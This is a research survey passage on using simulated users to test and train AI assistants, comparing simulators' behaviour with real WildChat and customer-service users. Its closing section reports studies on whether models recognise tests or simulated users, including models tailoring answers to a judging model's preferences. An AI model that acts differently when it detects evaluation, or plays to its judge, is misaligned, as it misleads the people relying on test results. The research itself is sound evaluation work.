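At several points in these conversations, the customer chooses among a few possible moves. When the agent asks a question, the customer can answer only that question, volunteer another detail, or say they don't know. After an error, they can object, rephrase the request, or give up. A logit model could estimate the probability of each move from what has just happened and how long the conversation has lasted.

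Suppose that after the agent's first error, the customer's utilities are 0 for rephrasing, −0.5 for objecting and −2.5 for giving up. The customer then rephrases 59 per cent of the time, objects 36 per cent and gives up 5 per cent. If every further error raises the utility of giving up by 0.8, the probability of giving up after the fourth error rises to 36 per cent. An agent that needs several attempts would do much worse with these customers than with customers who always cooperate.

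The published rates are not enough to estimate such a model. Zhou and colleagues counted words that suggest frustration or a change of plan in all of a customer's messages, without checking whether the agent had just made an error. A patient customer with a bad agent could therefore object at the same rate per message as an impatient customer with a good one. To estimate the model, someone would have to label each agent error in the conversations and the customer's next move.

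Estimating lasting differences between customers requires several conversations per person. In the Carnegie Mellon study, 451 people produced 495 conversations, so most people completed only one task, which makes it hard to tell whether a person was impatient or the task was annoying. Seshadri and colleagues' participants completed four tasks each, which would allow a mixed logit or a latent class model with, say, patient and impatient types. An ordered logit could also model the participants' ratings, with each higher rating requiring satisfaction to cross a higher threshold.

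Other customer behaviour isn't a choice from a short list. A customer may describe an item vaguely, mistype an order number, misunderstand the rules or write in a dialect the agent handles badly. A researcher can code a message as polite or impolite, but the agent responds to the words themselves, and two equally polite messages can lead it to different bookings.

One solution would be to use a choice model to select the customer's next move and a language model to put it into words. The developer would have to check that the language model's message matches the selected move. In the test with GPT-5 mini, instructions to behave more like a person reduced the share of polite messages only from 44 to 28 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for people. If the choice model selects an objection but the language model writes an apology and accepts the wrong booking, the estimated probabilities no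 longer describe the customer that the agent meets.

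## Coding and writing conversations: simulated users compared with real ones

The simulated customers in τ-bench all follow written instructions. People who ask a chatbot to fix a program or draft a letter have no script, and they ask in very different ways. Some paste an error message without explanation, while others describe the whole project first. A simulator can write believable messages of both kinds but produce them in very different proportions from real users.

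Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, checked the proportions for 24 simulators. They sampled 5,000 English conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between real users and ChatGPT or GPT-4. GPT-4o summarized what each user wanted, and each simulator pursued the same goals with a newer assistant, so every real conversation had a simulated counterpart.

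### From conversations to types of user

The comparison has four steps:

1. A language model describes how the user behaved in each conversation. It covers six facets: how they made requests, how they responded to the assistant, what background they gave, their style, and two standard classifications of what each message does, such as informing or asking. It leaves out the topic.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers.
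3. A clustering algorithm sorts the real and simulated conversations together into 500 types.
4. The researchers compare P(c), the share of real conversations in type c, with Q(c), the share of simulated ones.

Step 1 matters. When Mehri and colleagues skipped it and embedded the conversations directly, all the simulators looked close to real users because both groups discussed the same topics. The types also make sense to people. Fifteen annotators saw sets of three descriptions, two from the same type, and picked the odd one out 87 per cent of the time.

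These types differ somewhat from the latent classes of a choice model because each conversation is classified separately. Someone who is curt in one conversation and chatty in another belongs to two types, so the method can't distinguish lasting differences between people from variation within one person.

A simulator can miss behaviours that real users show or invent behaviours that they rarely show. The forward KL divergence, the sum of P(c) ln(P(c)/Q(c)) over all types c, is most sensitive to missed behaviours. The backward divergence swaps P and Q and is most sensitive to invented behaviours.

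Suppose there are only three types of user. The first three rows show percentages.

| | Real users | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 45 | 5 | 25 |
| Detailed | 45 | 85 | 25 |
| Effusive | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Forward KL | – | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Backward KL | – | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Jensen–Shannon | – | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Only 5% of Simulator A's users are terse, compared with 45% of real users. This adds 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.05) = 0.99 to its forward divergence, though the detailed type offsets part of that. Simulator B produces effusive users at five times the real rate, which adds 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.80 to its backward divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the travel diary study also used, is sensitive to both underproducing and overproducing a type.

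### How far the simulators were from real users

The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between some of the simulators and real users. To find out how low the divergence could go, Mehri and colleagues also compared the real conversations with a second set of real conversations on similar topics.

| Simulator | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Second set of real users | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.25 | 0.47 |
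| GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| HumanLM (8 billion parameters, trained to simulate users) | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| UserLM (8 billion parameters, trained on WildChat users) | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.61 | 0.66 |

The figures appear to use natural logarithms, so the maximum is 0.69 rather than 1, and the weakest simulators hardly overlap with real users. Two random samples of 5,000 from one population would differ by about 0.025 through chance alone. The method therefore found almost no difference between the two sets of real users, while even the best simulators differ from real users by much more.

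The published forward and backward figures are nearly equal for most simulators (0.261 and 0.265 for GPT-5.4 on coding), but this is poor evidence that simulators miss and invent behaviours to the same extent, because smoothing can bring unequal figures close together. The researchers had to smooth the shares because a type with no simulated users would make the forward divergence infinite. Judging by the size of the published figures, they averaged each distribution with an even spread over all 500 types. In the three-type example, this would shrink simulator A's figures from 0.70 and 0.43 to 0.12 and 0.11.

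In coding conversations, the users simulated by Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for alternatives, rejected proposed solutions and spotted errors, as real users do. They did not reproduce real users' terse messages, businesslike exchanges and blunt orders, and they added enthusiasm, thanks, greetings and farewells that real users didn't express. GPT-4o was also too polite when it simulated a customer in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

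One likely reason is that developers train these models to be assistants. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which introduced UserLM, found that assistants prompted to play users reverted to the assistant's role in 20 to 60 per cent of conversations and rarely ended a conversation when a real user would have. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) found that models without assistant training predicted people's messages more accurately and captured more of their diversity. In a preliminary test by Mehri and colleagues, a small Qwen model was also closer to real writers before this training than after it.

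Larger models did not reliably do better. The divergence fell with size in the Gemma and gpt-oss families, but Llama's 8-billion-parameter model beat its 70-billion-parameter model. UserLM had the best score on writing, although its training data overlap with the conversations in the test. But in the customer-service test, it put nearly twice as many order numbers and other identifiers in each message as people did.

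Mixing two simulators sometimes helped. When a coin toss decided whether Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 played each user, the divergence on coding was 0.23, compared with 0.25 for either alone. Mixing helps when the simulators' errors partly cancel. In the three-type example, taking half of simulator A's users and half of simulator B's gives a population that is 15 per cent terse, 55 per cent detailed and 30 per cent effusive, with a divergence of 0.07. Errors don't cancel when both simulators make the same ones, and many simulators have similar errors. Nearly a third of the comparisons between simulators gave a divergence below 0.10. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to Gemma 4 31B, the better-scoring of the two, raised the divergence from 0.30 to 0.35. All the mixes were half and half, and fitting the proportions to real conversations might have worked better.

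Some of the gap may have causes other than the simulators. The real users talked to ChatGPT or GPT-4, while the simulated users talked to a newer assistant that probably gave them less to complain about. The comparison between two sets of real users doesn't account for this, because both sets used the older assistants. A short summary of someone's goal also leaves out what they already knew and had tried. Mehri and colleagues mention both problems and add that WildChat's users probably include unusually many software developers.

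### Training assistants on simulated users

A distributional gap matters only if it leads to worse assistants or wrong test results. Mehri and colleagues did not investigate whether it does. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained the same small assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, with different simulators and compared the results.

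In each training conversation, the simulator had a goal that the assistant could not see. After at most five exchanges, two language models that knew the goal scored the assistant's work from 0 to 10, and reinforcement learning trained the assistant to score higher. The four main simulators all used the same 14-billion-parameter model. The first had instructions to play a human user. The second began with a real user's first message and improvised the rest. The third had a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user who expects fast answers. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the fourth on WildChat users' messages, in much the same way as UserLM.

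They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants side by side. After each of at least five turns, the participant picked the better response, and the conversation continued from there.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first, % | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator vs untrained | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |
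| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs untrained | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with fine-tuned vs trained with role-playing simulator | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |

The three results are closely consistent with one another. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the last two rows imply that the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator should beat the untrained one 50.8 per cent of the time, so training with that simulator made almost no difference that people noticed.

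People compared only the plain role-playing simulator and the fine-tuned one. The evidence for the other simulators comes from WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations. The assistant writes the next response in each conversation, and language models check it against a list of requirements.

| Simulator used in training | Win rate against the untrained assistant, % |
|---|---|
| Role-playing | 55.4 |
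| Role-playing after a real first message | 59.9 |
| Role-playing with personas | 61.3 |
| The same, with a newer 32-billion-parameter model | 63.3 |
| Fine-tuned, 7 billion parameters | 67.9 |
| Fine-tuned, 14 billion parameters | 68.4 |
| Fine-tuned, 32 billion parameters | 75.0 |

Personas helped, but less than fine-tuning did. A larger role-playing model brought no significant gain, whereas the largest fine-tuned simulator produced a clearly better assistant. The advantage of fine-tuning may be smaller in practice than these figures suggest, because WildBench and the fine-tuned simulators' training data both come from WildChat users. On the writing tasks with human participants, the 14-billion-parameter version led the untrained assistant by 58 to 42 rather than 68 to 32.

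On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met about 13 percentage points more of the creative writing requirements than the one trained with the plain role-playing simulator. The two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that the user's behaviour matters less when a question has a correct answer.

A developer who tested each assistant only on the simulator used to train it would have missed this. When the plain role-playing simulator acted as the user, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5 out of 100 and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7. When the fine-tuned simulator acted as the user, they scored 72.9 and 82.5 respectively. To check that the second assistant wasn't ahead just because it was tested on the simulator it had trained with, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned another simulator on later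 conversations with different assistants. The gap was again about ten points. Testing on a simulator not used in training costs little and would have exposed the problem before anyone paid 283 people.

These results fit the finding that prompted models behave unlike real users, but they don't show that a lower divergence in Mehri and colleagues' test predicts a better assistant. Showing that would require training assistants with many simulators, then comparing the simulators' ranking by divergence with their ranking by the quality of the assistants they produced. The assistant was also very small by current standards, and a stronger one might gain less from any of the simulators.

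### When the treatment changes the user

Developers often use simulated users to compare two versions of an assistant, with the same persona talking to each. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a trial can compare two different groups of people without anyone noticing.

In one example, a language model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to a health coach. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and the other keeps it general. The prompt doesn't specify how fit the man is, so the model makes up a fitness level that suits the conversation. It may play him as a serious athlete with the technical coach and as someone who rarely exercises with the other. If the second man is more satisfied, his coach may be better, or he may just be easier to please.

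This can mislead badly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of real users are athletes and satisfaction is measured from 0 to 10.

| | Technical coach | General coach |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes' satisfaction | 6 | 5 |
| Other people's satisfaction | 8 | 7 |
| Average for real users | 7 | 6 |
| Share of simulated users who become athletes | 90% | 10% |
| Average for simulated users | 6.2 | 6.8 |

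Everyone prefers the technical coach by one point, yet the simulated trial favours the other by 0.6. Lin and colleagues express this as

true effect = observed effect − selection bias

where the selection bias is the difference in satisfaction that comes only from the change in who the users are. Here it is −1.6, and −0.6 − (−1.6) = 1.

Statisticians call this problem confounding. It is common when people choose their own treatment, as when athletes seek out technical coaches. Randomised trials normally prevent it, but assigning the coaches at random does not work here because the user's missing characteristics arise after the assignment. A mixed logit avoids the problem because it fixes each person's tastes before any alternatives appear.

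Lin and colleagues test for such drift by asking simulated users about things the treatment could not have changed, such as their race or citizenship. Epidemiologists call these negative control outcomes. If 30 per cent of the users who talked to one coach say they are Republicans, and 50 per cent of those who talked to another do, the trial has compared different kinds of people.

The experiments used six language models. In one experiment, the simulated users read a statement for or against making border security a priority and then answered a poll question about illegal immigration. In the others, an assistant praised or criticized a book or film, and the users rated how likely they were to read or watch it. Before any correction, the two groups usually differed on the control questions, by amounts that varied widely between models. Two of the smaller models showed very little drift in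 the film experiment, perhaps because they are worse at inferring a coherent person from the conversation.

Some of the differences are noise. Most models answered each question 30 times per persona and condition, so chance alone would produce an average gap of about 10 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. Gemini 3 Flash answered only five times, which raises that gap to about 25 points. Some control questions in the poll experiment were also doubtful. One was whether dealing with terrorism should be a government priority, and a statement about national security could change a real person's answer to that.

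The researchers remedy this by adding the missing characteristics to the personas. After a first round, they ask the simulated users in both groups about their religion, for example. For each persona, they pick one of its answers at random, add it to that persona in both groups, and restart the trial. They repeat this with further questions until the groups match on the control questions.

In the poll experiment this reduced the drift in most models, and the estimated effect of the statement stabilized after several rounds. With the assistants it worked for many models but hardly at all for gpt-oss-20b. Adding typical persona characteristics (region, income, education and marital status) at first made the drift worse in some models. Questions closely related to the trial, such as how the person felt about the local effects of immigration, were more useful.

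The experiments had no human participants, so they don't show whether the corrected effects are closer to the effects in real people. Each added characteristic may also make the simulated population less like the intended one. But the control questions take little effort to ask, and a large difference in something like race is a good reason to distrust a simulated trial.

### Sampling the behaviour before writing the words

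A language model prompted to simulate a user generates both the user's behaviour and the wording of the messages. *Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) separates the two. A program draws a behaviour profile from a distribution estimated on real conversations, and the language model only writes messages that fit the profile.

GPT-5 mini first compared 600 real coding conversations from WildChat and listed how users differ. The shorter of the two lists has 84 behaviours grouped into 40 characteristics. For example, 90 per cent of the conversations had no greeting, and in 61 per cent the user gave direct commands.

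To create a simulated user, the program goes through the characteristics in random order. For each one, it looks up the real conversations that match the choices made so far, dropping the least relevant choices if fewer than ten conversations match. It then picks value v with probability

(n_v + 0.2) / (n + 0.2K)

where n is the number of matching conversations, n_v is how many of them have value v, and K is the number of possible values. If 14 of 20 matching users were blunt and there are three possible values, the next simulated user is blunt with a probability of 14.2/20.6, or 69 per cent. A value that none of the 20 users had still gets 1 per cent, so the program can produce combinations that don't occur in the data. It rules out behaviours that contradict each other.

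Triaridis and colleagues used Mehri and colleagues' method to evaluate the simulated users on the same 5,000 coding conversations, none of which they had used to build the list. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from real users. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because a different language model wrote the descriptions.

| Language model playing the user | Goal only | With a persona | With a sampled profile |
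|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The sampled profiles greatly improved the results for four of the five models, while personas from a large public collection did not help. A persona such as "bioinformatician" gives the language model little information about whether the user says hello. The best result is still far above the roughly 0.03 difference between two groups of real users. One reason may be that the program draws the profile without regard to the user's goal, although someone fixing a bug probably behaves differently from someone starting a new program.

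Describing real users individually is another option. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, trained a small model to read a conversation and write separate descriptions of the user's task and behaviour. With only the task description, the simulated users had a divergence of 0.35 from the real ones, and adding the behaviour description reduced it to 0.27. The test had only 700 conversations for 500 types, and two independent samples of that size from one population would differ by roughly 0.2, so 0.27 is a closer match than it appears. But the descriptions came from the same conversations that the simulator was trying to reproduce.

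A harder test simulated one conversation using a description of the same person's behaviour in another. This worked modestly better than using a stranger's description. A stranger's description was already much better than none, so most of the benefit came from making the simulator behave like a real person, even a different one.

People seem to have lasting habits. Given a conversation and four candidates, GPT-5.4 mini picked the one from the same person 44 per cent of the time, and 51 per cent when it saw the behaviour descriptions instead of the conversations. Random guessing would score 25 per cent.

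### Where a choice model could supply the probabilities

Triaridis and colleagues' program uses smoothed frequencies, which describe how users behaved with the assistants in the data, but a developer testing a new assistant needs to know how users would respond to it. A choice model like the one suggested for τ-bench's customers could estimate this from features of the assistant's last response, such as its length or whether it contained an error. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) notes that predicting a user's action is a classification problem when there are few possible actions, but that even defining a meaningful probability distribution over everything a user might type is difficult. A language model would therefore still have to write the user's messages.

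*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) shows that matching the frequencies is not enough. The study compared real users' messages with simulated ones in WildChat conversations, at the point where the user had stated a position and the assistant had just endorsed or challenged it. How often real users pushed back depended on the assistant's stance. The main GPT simulator's pushback varied far less with stance, and it tended to repeat its request instead of pushing back. It objected mainly when the assistant was factually wrong, even if the assistant was agreeing with the user. Showing it real examples did not help, but instructions that limited its knowledge restored the effect of the assistant's stance. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real users.

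Suppose real users push back 10 per cent of the time when the assistant endorses their position and 25 per cent of the time when it challenges them. In a logit model, a challenge then raises the utility of pushing back by ln(0.25/0.75) − ln(0.10/0.90) = 1.1. If the assistant challenges users half of the time, they push back 17.5 per cent of the time overall. A simulator that pushes back 17.5 per cent of the time, whatever the assistant does, would match this overall rate. If a new version of the assistant challenges users 80 per cent of the time, real users will push back 22 per cent of the time, but the simulator will still do so 17.5 per cent of the time.

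Nobody appears to have tested a simulator in which a fitted choice model supplies these probabilities. Estimates from existing records would be confounded, because an assistant is more likely to challenge users who are wrong, and those users may be more or less stubborn than others. The developer could avoid this by having the assistant randomly vary its responses for a small share of real users.

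### Can assistants tell that a user is simulated?

A test with simulated users would be misleading if the assistant recognised them and treated them differently, even if their behaviour were otherwise realistic. A simple classifier trained on Mehri and colleagues' behaviour descriptions could tell real users from simulated ones with 91 to 99.6 per cent accuracy, depending on the simulator. But the classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples and saw descriptions of complete conversations, so an assistant might not notice the difference during a conversation.

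No study seems to have directly measured whether assistants recognise simulated users and change their behaviour as a result. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) comes close. It measured how often a language model classified conversations as tests when asked directly. The rate was at least 98.9 per cent for traditional handcrafted tests and 5.4 per cent for real conversations with GPT-5.2. Simulated deployments, which were designed to resemble real use, had rates no more than 2.6 times those of real conversations. These rates measure recognition of tests rather than of simulated users, and an unnatural task could reveal a test even if the user were human.

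*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) examined whether language models can identify the model they are talking to. They could often identify models from their own family and sometimes models from other families. When they had the other model's identity, they adapted, for example by tailoring their answers to the known preferences of a model that was judging them. An assistant tested on users simulated by a related model might adapt in a similar way, but the study did not compare simulated users with people.

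A direct test would have to separate the effect of recognizing a simulated user from ordinary adaptation, because an assistant should answer a terse message differently from a chatty one whoever wrote it. Researchers could give the assistant identical messages and vary only whether they tell it that the user is a person or a program. If its answers changed, they could then check how often it concludes that the user is a program without being told.
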